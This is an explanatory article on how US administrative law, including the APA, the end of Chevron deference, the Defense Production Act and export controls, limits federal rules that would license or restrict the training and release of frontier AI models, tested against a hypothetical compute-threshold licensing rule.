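# Administrative-law limits on US federal rules that restrict frontier AI development

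## How a federal agency gets power to make rules, and how courts check it

Administrative law governs what government agencies may do, what steps they must follow, and how courts review the result. In the United States, it applies to any federal agency that might try to restrict artificial intelligence. Its central statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which President Truman signed on June 11, 1946. The Act has two main parts, according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). Sections 551 to 559 cover how agencies act, and sections 701 to 706 cover how courts review them.

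### Where an agency's power comes from

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The Food and Drug Administration can keep an unapproved drug off the market, but it cannot keep an unsafe car off the road, however good its reasons, because Congress gave that job to a different agency. Section 558(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires an agency's rules, orders and penalties to stay within the authority Congress delegated to it. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves where that authority ends and may not defer to an agency's own reading of an unclear statute.

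The President can use an executive order, which is a written instruction to the executive branch, to tell agencies which of their powers to use and how soon. He cannot use one to give them new powers or to fill a gap in the statutes. The Constitution gives him some powers directly, such as command of the armed forces, but it leaves making general rules for private industry to Congress.

The Supreme Court held President Trump to this limit in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) (edited opinion reprinted in May and Myers, *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*, 2026). Trump had declared national emergencies and imposed tariffs under a 1977 statute that lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency. The government conceded that he had no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so his authority had to come from the statute. The Court held that the statute did not authorize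 tariffs.

Executive orders on AI have the same limit. In October 2023, President Biden used Executive Order 14110 to direct the Commerce Department to define which AI models would trigger reporting duties for their developers. Executive orders are also weak because the next president can revoke them with a signature, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is Trump's main order on frontier AI. It directs several departments to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*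 (2026). Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

That sentence withholds a power, but it does not stop an agency from using a power it already has under a statute, and section 5 of the order leaves those existing powers unchanged. In the same month, the government used export-control law to restrict two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

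### Frontier models, compute thresholds and the sample rule

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Lawmakers single these models out partly because a model's abilities are hard to predict before its developer builds it, and some may remain unknown afterwards. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives this reason and compares how drafters have tried to define the category.

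The government could restrict such a model at two main points, training and release. In training, the developer builds the model by running an enormous number of calculations over data. At release, people outside the company get to use the model, either through an online service or by downloading it. A limit on training takes effect before there is anything to test, so the agency must argue from a forecast. With a limit on release, the agency can examine a finished model, but by then the developer may already be using it in-house, or a thief may have copied it. Some drafters therefore also cover internal use. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

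Drafters often use a training compute threshold to decide which models a law covers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a common threshold is 10^26 operations.

| Measure | Training compute | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023), interim definition | Over 10^26 operations, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | President Trump revoked it in 2025 |
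| California's SB 1047 (2024), final version | Over 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 creates a presumption that the model is covered | The European Commission can also designate models on other evidence | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Over 10^26, counting later substantial modifications | Heavier duties for developers with larger revenue and AI spending | Bill, not enacted |

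A compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so it knows in advance whether it needs permission, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. As developers find more efficient methods, they can build a highly capable model with fewer operations and stay under the threshold. An early version of SB 1047 addressed this by also covering any model likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped that clause and added the cost condition, which guards against the opposite problem of covering models that have become cheap to train.

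If Congress writes the number into a statute, it is hard to challenge in court and slow to change. Congress can instead let an agency set it by regulation, which the agency can update more easily but opponents can challenge on more grounds. The FRONTIER Act would combine these approaches by setting the number initially at 10^26 and letting a Commerce Department official raise it.

The sections that follow test one invented rule, the sample rule, against each legal requirement:

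> No one may train an AI model using more than 10^26 operations without a licence from the agency, or release such a model before it passes a safety test.

The rule limits both training and release because courts may treat the two limits differently. It doesn't specify an agency because the first difficulty is finding one with the power to issue it.

### Whether federal law already requires a licence

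As of December 2026, no federal statute expressly requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. Congress has considered several proposals but enacted none. The FRONTIER Act would license the outside organizations that check developers' safety measures, but it would not create a general licence for models. Its emergency power to halt a model would be available only after the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

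Senators were working on a similar proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and to let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and aides were still discussing how much power the government would have.

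Instead, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments on internal controls and independent audits at the White House at the end of September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the result as a self-regulatory framework. In December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors. The accord remained "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that misses the deadline breaks a promise to the President but does not, by that alone, break a federal rule.

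The federal tests described here do not apply to state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, because states make laws under their own power rather than power Congress gives a federal agency. Congress could still override these laws.

### Rules, orders and guidance

An agency that has power can use it in several ways, and its choice affects how much procedure it must follow and how easily anyone can challenge its action.

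A rule binds everyone it describes and applies to future conduct. The sample rule would bind every developer that wants to cross the compute threshold, including companies that do not exist yet. The formal definition, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, also covers some statements of "particular applicability". ACUS links that phrase to decisions such as setting the rates a company may charge.

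An order decides a particular case. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's two models is an example, since it concerned one company and named products. Licensing decisions are also orders under the APA, so if the sample rule took effect, the agency would issue an order each time it granted or refused a developer permission to train. The APA prescribes almost no steps for deciding a single case unless another statute requires a formal hearing, so these decisions would involve far less required procedure than the rule itself. Most government decisions are made in this informal way.

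Guidance sets out an agency's view without binding anyone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, for example, recommends ways for companies to manage the dangers of their systems, but companies may ignore it. But Capozzi (2026) points out in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine* that companies often obey guidance because they expect the agency to take action against those that do not. If the Commerce Department had power to punish unsafe releases and published a list of the tests it thought adequate, few developers would want to skip them.

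Capozzi, who favours tight limits on agencies, also warns that an agency can adopt a new reading of an old statute and announce it by bringing a case against one company, which is less visible than making a rule. A rule normally applies only to what happens after it takes effect, but in an enforcement case the agency argues that the law already prohibited what the company did. A developer might therefore finish training a model before learning that it needed permission.

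### From statute to ruling

The sample rule would pass through six stages, assuming that the agency took the ordinary route.

1. **Statute.** Congress passes an act that gives the agency some power over the subject. The act may be new, or it may be decades old and say nothing about AI, in which case the agency's lawyers must argue that its words reach AI training.
2. **Proposal.** The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal.
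3. **Comments.** Anyone may send in data, views or arguments. AI companies might argue that 10^26 is the wrong number, and safety researchers might submit evidence that smaller models can also be dangerous. The agency has to consider this material and answer the significant points.
4. **Final rule.** The agency publishes the final text with a statement of its basis and purpose, in most cases at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. It must also send the rule to both houses of Congress, which can pass a resolution to cancel it.
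5. **Lawsuit.** A developer asks a federal court to strike the rule down. Cases take time, so the developer will probably also ask the court to put the rule on hold. Section 705 of the APA allows this where it is necessary to prevent irreparable injury.
6. **Ruling.** The court examines the record and either leaves the rule in place or sets it aside, in whole or in part.

An agency can sometimes skip the proposal and comment stages, for instance when a rule involves military or foreign affairs. Congress can also exempt a whole program from most of the APA, as it has for export controls.

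### The grounds for striking a rule down

Section 706 of *Title 5* of the U.S. Code lists six grounds on which a court must "hold unlawful and set aside" an agency's action. Four of them matter for the sample rule. The other two concern formal hearings and the rare cases in which a court decides the facts for itself.

The most basic objection to a rule is that the agency went beyond its statutory authority. For example, if Congress had told an agency only to develop voluntary technical standards for AI, the agency could not use that statute to require licences, even if it had followed the rulemaking procedure correctly and had excellent evidence of danger.

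**The action violates the Constitution.** A rule can fail on this ground even if Congress clearly authorized it. A developer might argue that Congress gave the agency too much of its lawmaking power, or that the agency enforces the rule in a way the Constitution forbids. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud in in-house proceedings, because the defendant had a right to a jury trial. An AI agency that planned to fine unlicensed developers without going to court would have to account for that decision.

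**The agency skipped a required procedure.** If the agency issued the sample rule without asking for comments, and no exception applied, a court could set the rule aside without deciding whether it was wise. However, the Supreme Court ruled in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about nuclear power regulation, that courts cannot add procedures for ordinary rulemaking beyond those the law requires.

**The action is arbitrary and capricious.** A court asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence and gave reasons that fit it, not whether the judges would have chosen the same policy. An agency would risk losing in court if it chose a threshold of 10^26 because earlier documents had used it and never explained why that figure separates dangerous models from safe ones.

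A challenger needs to win on only one of these grounds. Section 706 also requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm, so a mistake that made no difference does not count. An agency that loses because it skipped a required procedure or gave weak reasons can usually fix the problem by redoing the work, which takes months or years. If the court finds that the statute never gave the agency the power, the agency must find another statute or wait for Congress to pass one.

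## How courts read an agency's statute since the end of Chevron deference

From 1984 to 2024, an agency could win a lawsuit over an unclear statute even when the judge thought its opponent had the better reading. Lawyers call this practice Chevron deference, after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024. An agency that issued the sample rule today would have to convince a judge that the best reading of its statute covers AI training and release.

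### Chevron's two steps

The Chevron case was about air pollution permits. The Clean Air Act required a permit for building or modifying a "stationary source" of pollution, but it did not say whether a source was a whole plant or each machine inside it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the whole plant. A company could then avoid the permit requirement when one machine polluted more, as long as it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's choice using a two-step test.

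1. The judge asks whether Congress directly addressed the precise question, using the ordinary tools of interpretation. If Congress did, its answer settles the case.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous on the point, the judge accepts the agency's reading as long as it is a permissible one, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, describes how Chevron deference worked in a case about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that a motor above 1 horsepower is not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won without the court having to decide whether such a motor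 is small.

The justices justified the second step by presuming that Congress wants an agency to fill gaps in the statute it administers. An agency could also change its reading when a new administration took office. Under *Brand X* (2005), it could replace a court's earlier reading unless that court had held the statute unambiguous.

By 2024 Chevron deference had many exceptions. Judges mostly deferred to readings that an agency had adopted through notice and comment or a formal hearing. They did not defer on questions of deep economic and political significance, an exception tied to the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, though lower courts still did.

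### Loper Bright and the best reading

The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for monitors on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section requires judges to defer to an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but does not require deference on questions of law.

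Roberts also rejected the presumption that Congress means for agencies to resolve ambiguities in statutes. He wrote that a statute is often ambiguous because Congress never considered the question, which does not mean Congress decided to let an agency answer it. Judges also interpret unclear statutes in lawsuits that involve no agency, and there they look for the best reading. He saw no reason to do anything else when an agency is a party, writing that if a reading "is not the best, it is not permissible".

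Justice Kagan argued in dissent that some statutory words have no single best meaning. For example, Congress once told two agencies to restore the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon without saying how much aircraft noise was acceptable. In her view, a judge who picks a number is making policy, and knows less about the subject than the agency does. Chief Justice Roberts answered that courts had handled technical statutes before Chevron was decided in 1984, with help from the parties' briefs and the agency's experience.

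The end of Chevron deference matters most in close cases. At the Supreme Court argument in *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2024), which the Court decided together with *Loper Bright*, Justice Sotomayor asked why the agency should not prevail when the competing readings stand at 51 to 49. Under Chevron, an agency could win even if its reading was the slightly weaker one, but now it would lose.

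Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), an agency's reading of its statute still counts to the extent that it persuades the judge. A judge gives the reading more weight if the agency considered the question thoroughly, reasoned well and kept to the same position over time. According to the Supreme Court, a reading can be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. An AI agency's evidence that certain models can help people build weapons could therefore influence how a judge reads the word "hazardous". Its opinion that the word "operate" includes "train" would get little extra weight, because judges can interpret ordinary verbs as well as the agency can.

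Loper Bright did not overturn earlier decisions that upheld specific agency actions under Chevron, including Chevron's own holding on the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. This protects few AI rules, because agencies had issued few of them by 2024.

The decision also rests on the APA alone, though Justice Thomas wrote separately that deference violates the Constitution too. Roman Martinez, a lawyer for the fishing companies, had warned the Court that a ruling based only on the APA might leave doubt about cases outside section 706. If an AI company challenges an export-control order, the government could try to use that doubt, because most of the APA does not cover such orders.

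### When the statute gives the agency a choice

Loper Bright still allows some deference to agencies. When the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a decision to the agency, a judge must respect that choice.

Roberts gave examples of statutory wording that gives an agency discretion. Some statutes tell an agency to define a term: companies must report a defect in a nuclear facility that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Others let an agency fill in the details of a scheme. Still others use flexible words such as "reasonable"; one provision, for example, directs the EPA to regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". The judge decides how much discretion such a statute grants and whether the agency stayed within it. The agency must still give good reasons for its choice, but the judge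 does not decide whether that choice was the best one.

A general power to issue rules is not enough. The grant must also give the agency "some degree of discretion", according to Judkins, a panelist quoted in a Thomson Reuters report on how courts have applied the decision that ended Chevron deference.

Two imaginary clauses show how much depends on the wording. Suppose Congress passed the first in 1985 and the second in 2027.

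> Clause A: No one may operate a hazardous computing system without a license from the Secretary.
>
> Clause B: No one may release a hazardous AI model, as the Secretary defines that term by regulation, until it has passed the safety tests the Secretary determines are appropriate.

The Secretary issues the sample rule under clause A, arguing that a data centre training a powerful model is a hazardous computing system. Under Chevron, a judge might have found "hazardous" ambiguous and upheld the training licence because the Secretary's reading was permissible. Under Loper Bright, the judge would ask what the words meant in 1985 and read them alongside the rest of the act. If the neighbouring provisions dealt with computers that control chemical plants, the judge might conclude that a hazardous system is one that can injure people when it malfunctions, rather than one that produces dangerous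 software. The Secretary would then lose, even if the judge found the question close. The release test would be even harder to defend, because giving someone a finished model is not operating a computer.

Now the Secretary issues the same rule under clause B and defines a hazardous AI model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Congress left the choice of definition to the Secretary, so a developer could not defeat the rule just by showing that a definition based on measured abilities would be better. The developer would have to challenge the Secretary's reasons. A judge could still hold that a definition covering every spam filter goes beyond the meaning of "hazardous."

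The training licence would probably fail even under clause B, because the clause covers only release and lets the Secretary define "hazardous AI model" but not decide which activities need permission. A judge could therefore uphold the release test and strike down the training licence. The same issue arises in real bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which would let an official raise its compute threshold. If the official lowered the threshold instead, a developer could argue that the Act did not authorize the change, and would have a good chance of winning however strong the safety evidence was.

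### The net neutrality ruling

Clause A resembles a real dispute over broadband. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) based its rules on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which puts heavy duties on any company that offers a "telecommunications service", a service that transmits a user's information without changing it. A company that offers only an "information service", a "capability" for retrieving, storing or processing information, does not have those duties. Congress did not explicitly classify broadband as either one.

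The FCC treated internet access as an information service from the late 1990s. It dropped that classification in 2015 under President Obama, restored it in 2018 under President Trump and dropped it again in 2024 under President Biden. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld both the 2015 and 2018 decisions, although they contradict each other, because it found each reading of the statute permissible under Chevron.

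The Sixth Circuit set aside the FCC's 2024 order in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). The broadband companies first argued that *Brand X* had settled the question, because in that case the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's 2002 ruling that cable internet was an information service. The judges disagreed, reasoning that *Loper Bright* preserves holdings about specific agency actions and that the 2024 order was a different action.

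The judges then read the statute for themselves. They used dictionaries from the 1990s to define "capability" as an ability or power. On that reading, a broadband provider offers an information service because it gives its customers the ability to retrieve a film from Netflix's servers, even though the provider does not store the film. They also found support in a policy statement in the 1996 act, which favours an internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and in the older regulatory categories that Congress had written into the act.

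The FCC replied that this logic would make telephone companies information services too, because a caller retrieves information from the person at the other end. The judges answered that a telephone company merely transmits what the speakers create during the call. That distinction is debatable, so under Chevron the FCC might well have won. The broadband companies also didn't need the major questions doctrine. Another panel had relied on it to put the order on hold in August 2024, but the January ruling rested on the ordinary meaning of the text.

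The FCC's changes of position also hurt its case, because the judges gave weight to its view from the years after Congress passed the act, and that view favoured the companies. An AI agency could face the same problem if it had long treated a statute as a basis for voluntary standards and then claimed that the statute let it license training. Developers would quote its earlier documents in court.

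The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2025. In August, public interest groups decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, though they called the ruling "spectacularly wrong", according to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule*. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the ruling requires the FCC to treat broadband as an information service. Unless another court disagrees, a later commission will need a new statute to change that classification.

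### How often agencies win

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), the main study of appeals courts under Chevron, examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013 in decisions citing Chevron. The courts applied Chevron deference to 77% of the interpretations and upheld 71% of all the interpretations. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the courts applied deference than when they did not.

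The newest count, *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), found 91 lower-court decisions that seriously engaged with the new approach in the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. It counted a decision as an agency win whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if the rule was later struck down for another reason.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
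|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision had already settled it | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The court found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| The best reading gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous statute | 49 | 27 (55%) |
| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Judges weighed Skidmore's factors in only 15 of the 49 cases. Agencies won 8 of those, about the same share as in the other cases, so Skidmore does not seem to have helped them much.

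Goodwin and Holm compare the overall win rate of 57% with 77.4%, which they cite as Barnett and Walker's win rate under Chevron, and with 56% under Skidmore. Using 77.4% exaggerates the fall because it leaves out the older cases in which courts did not defer. Barnett and Walker's overall rate of 71% is a fairer baseline, and it makes the drop about 14 points. With only 91 cases, chance alone could move the 57% figure by around ten points in either direction.

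A Justice Department attorney sees less of a change. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reported the view of Lindsay Clayton, who works on tax litigation at the department, that appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings. Clayton told a panel covered by Thomson Reuters that win rates were "pretty consistent" so far. The first remark fits Goodwin and Holm's count, in which courts upheld agencies 57% of the time. The second is harder to reconcile with that count, unless the mix of cases differs.

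The cases that reach a judge are not typical, so none of these figures gives the odds for the sample rule. A study described on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, found that opponents had challenged only 397 of 1,870 major rules issued over about 24 years. Companies tend to sue when they have a lot to lose and think they can win, and a licence requirement for frontier training would clearly give them a lot to lose.

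Agencies and their opponents also adjust to new law. If agencies drop their boldest readings while challengers start bringing weaker cases, the agencies' win rate can stay level even though they have lost considerable power. In the older study, judges decided when to apply Chevron and may have applied it more readily when the agency already had a good case, so deference may not explain the whole 25-point gap. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, urges researchers to pay less attention to how courts phrase the test and more to the courts' working capacity, such as the number of judges and clerks.

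The table's 89% needs the most careful reading. A judge who says that Congress gave the agency discretion has already largely decided to rule for it, and one who calls a statute unambiguous has often already rejected the agency's reading. Agencies therefore cannot expect to win 89% of the time just because a statute contains the word "appropriate". Many of the disputed terms also come from fields far from technology, such as "crime of child abuse" in deportation law.

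Goodwin and Holm think that courts review delegated discretion much as they applied Chevron's second step. Ryan Mulvey, who worked on the challengers' brief in Loper Bright, disputes this in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). Mulvey argues that a judge must now find the grant of discretion in the statute and determine its limits before the agency gets any discretion. This difference matters for clause A, which contains no such grant. It would matter less for clause B, where the grant is plain and the dispute would be about its limits.

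### What the change means for AI

At the Supreme Court argument in January 2024, Justice Kagan asked Martinez to imagine that Congress passes an AI bill that delegates many decisions to agencies. She said the bill would also have unintended gaps, because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on this subject. She thought Congress would want people who understand AI, and who answer to an elected president, to fill those gaps. "We don't even know what the questions are about AI", she said of the justices. Martinez replied that Congress could give agencies some policymaking discretion over AI, but that interpreting the finished law was the courts' job. In her dissent that June, Kagan listed the rules that will "constrain the development of A.I." among the matters on which she expected judges to play a commanding role.

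Both sides accept that Congress can openly give an agency discretion. They disagree about gaps that Congress leaves by accident, and AI statutes are likely to contain many of them. A statute that sets a threshold of 10^26 operations might not specify whether to count the computing power a developer uses to generate training data with an older model. Under Chevron the agency could have settled that question, but now a judge makes the final decision unless Congress has told the agency to decide how to count.

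A month before the decision that ended Chevron deference, Bullock feared that it would hinder AI regulation more than most other regulation. Courts had deferred most readily on technical questions in fast-changing fields, and AI fits that description unusually well. Bullock also expected agencies to become more reluctant to adopt controversial readings of their statutes.

People who want light regulation of AI can welcome the ruling for the same reasons, as Bullock acknowledged. Justice Gorsuch made the general case for it in his concurrence, writing that courts would now decide cases "without any systemic bias in the government's favor". Mulvey argues that the ruling makes Congress take responsibility for legislating instead of leaving the work to unelected officials. Congress, though, has so far not passed a licensing rule for frontier AI.

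How much the ruling weakens AI regulation depends on which powers needed deference. Bullock expected the biggest losses where agencies apply old statutes to new technology. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" whose wording dates from 1938. Without Chevron, it could still use that ban against a company that lies about its model's safety, but it would have more trouble arguing that releasing an untested model is "unfair" in itself. Bullock thought that a new law giving the Commerce Department discretion to define "frontier model" would be safe, and the outcomes of the 18 discretion cases are consistent with that.

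The end of Chevron deference may matter less for the sample rule than this suggests. A nationwide licence for frontier training is so significant that judges might have refused to defer even before 2024. The change matters more for smaller technical rules, such as one on whether giving a business partner early access counts as a "release". Such rules were too modest to trigger the exception for significant questions, and they cover details that Congress often leaves out of statutes.

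The loss of deference also limits officials who want to regulate less. In Chevron, the Court upheld a reading that loosened a pollution rule, and the FCC later used deference to defend both adopting and repealing net neutrality rules. If Congress passes a licensing law for frontier models, a later administration will not be able to narrow it merely by offering a permissible reading. It will need to show that its reading is the best one, use discretion that Congress wrote into the law, or get Congress to pass a new act.

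## Which existing statutes could support a limit on training or release

An agency that wanted to issue the sample rule today would have to rely on a statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. The most thorough search for such statutes is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, in which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) ranks eleven areas of federal law by how much they could help the government track and license AI. LawAI's short answer to whether existing law could support a full licensing system is "no". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise concluded that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require approval to release a model.

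Some of the same statutes could still support a smaller measure, such as a duty to report a training run in advance. The government has used or threatened to use several of them on AI companies since 2023. One is the Export Control Reform Act, which covers exports and releases to foreign persons and was the basis of the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. The other main options are the Defense Production Act of 1950, a consumer protection statute and two emergency statutes.

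### The Defense Production Act and the duty to report

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 so that the Truman administration could direct industry during the Korean War. For "the national defense", the act lets the President put government orders ahead of private ones, subsidize production, and survey companies. Congress has widened the definition of that term several times, and it now covers homeland security, energy production, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure.

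The survey power in section 705 lets the President collect whatever information he decides, "in his discretion", that he needs to enforce or administer the act, whether by regulation, subpoena or other means. It also covers studies of how well American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, exercises the power on his behalf. BIS has mostly used it for one-off studies of industries that matter to defense, including a study of AI in 1994.

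In October 2023, President Biden put section 705 to a new use in Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing the largest models or intended to. Companies had to describe their training runs and the security around them, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected those weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in January 2024 that the department was preparing a survey, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), and selected companies received one that month.

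In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reporting permanent, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it planned to cross either of two thresholds in the following six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the figures:

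- a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in the sample rule;
- a computing cluster with network links of at least 300 gigabits per second that can perform at least 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Real training runs use only part of that speed, so about a month is more realistic.

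According to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, BIS would respond to a company's notification by sending questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. BIS could then ask for clarification, due within 7 days. The questions would have to cover red-team results and the protection of model weights, but could also cover other topics. A company that refused to answer would risk civil and criminal penalties.

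### Production and restriction

Opponents had attacked the reporting duty well before BIS wrote the proposed rule. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member from South Carolina asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" The member argued that the DPA is for wars and emergencies, that the country was not at war, and that the new powers had no natural end because AI would never go away. The attorneys general of 20 states had written to the Commerce Secretary that the reporting system lacked legal authority. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule for similar reasons. LawAI quotes the shortest version of the objection, that the act is about "production… not restriction".

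Bullock replied that the critics' policy argument was reasonable but their legal argument was weak. Nothing in the DPA limits section 705 to surveys with an end date, and the act's definition of national defense covers much more than weapons. Presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from military production, such as keeping natural gas flowing to California in the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. Even so, the proposal was unusual. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he complained that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

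Bullock has the better reading of section 705, although the safety rationale in BIS's proposal was easier to attack than the rest. The section lets the President collect information only if it helps him enforce or administer the DPA, or shows how well American industry can support national defense. BIS said it needed the reports to decide whether the government should stimulate the development of models, and to make sure that models "operate in a safe and reliable manner". The first purpose fits an act that pays for production, but the second fits less easily because the act has no title on the safety of civilian products. BIS could answer that the armed forces will come to depend on these models, so a study of what industry can supply has to cover whether they work safely. A judge would now decide that question without deferring to BIS, though the words "in his discretion" give the President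 some of the latitude that *Loper Bright* left in place.

No court reached the question, because the companies with the clearest right to sue showed no wish to. In its comment, Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of four times and to allow more time to answer. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Neither objected to mandatory reporting itself. BIS had still not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the proposal but did not change section 705, so a later administration could propose the same rule again.

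BIS could not use section 705 for the sample rule, because a power to ask questions does not include a power to forbid the activity. BIS could learn of a large training run six months ahead and demand the test results afterwards, but it could not refuse permission for the run or make release depend on a passing score. The 2024 proposal also covered only tests a company had conducted, so a developer that ran none would have had no results to report.

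### Steering chips and contracts under Title I

Under section 101(a) in Title I of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), as amended, the President can require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of its other work. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote national defense. Anyone who willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. For a frontier developer, the main deterrent would probably be the prison term its executives could face, because the fine is trivial for a company of that size.

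LawAI describes two ways an agency could use these Title I powers as a partial licence. The agency could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or it could order a company that does not meet them to put other work ahead of training frontier models. Either method would limit training indirectly, by reducing the resources a developer has available for it. LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and thinks it is unlikely.

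Section 101(b) of the act bars the President from using these powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he makes two findings. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and the government must be unable to meet its defense needs in any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might meet the first condition. The second fits a government that needs the chips for itself, not one that wants to keep them from a company whose next model looks dangerous. A limit on release would be even harder to justify, because anyone who has the weights can easily copy them, so a finished model is not scarce.

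Past practice helps the government a little more than LawAI allows. According to LawAI's survey, no administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, counts the redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic as a use of Title I's broader powers, and one measure supports him. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency relied on the allocation power to hold exports of masks and gloves until it had decided whether to keep them in the country, which worked much like a permit requirement for exporters. The sample rule differs in that it would hold back training without securing anything for anyone else, while the agency held back masks so that American hospitals could have them.

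In February 2026 the government threatened to use Title I for the opposite purpose, to loosen a company's restrictions on its model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he might invoke the DPA if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms within days. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

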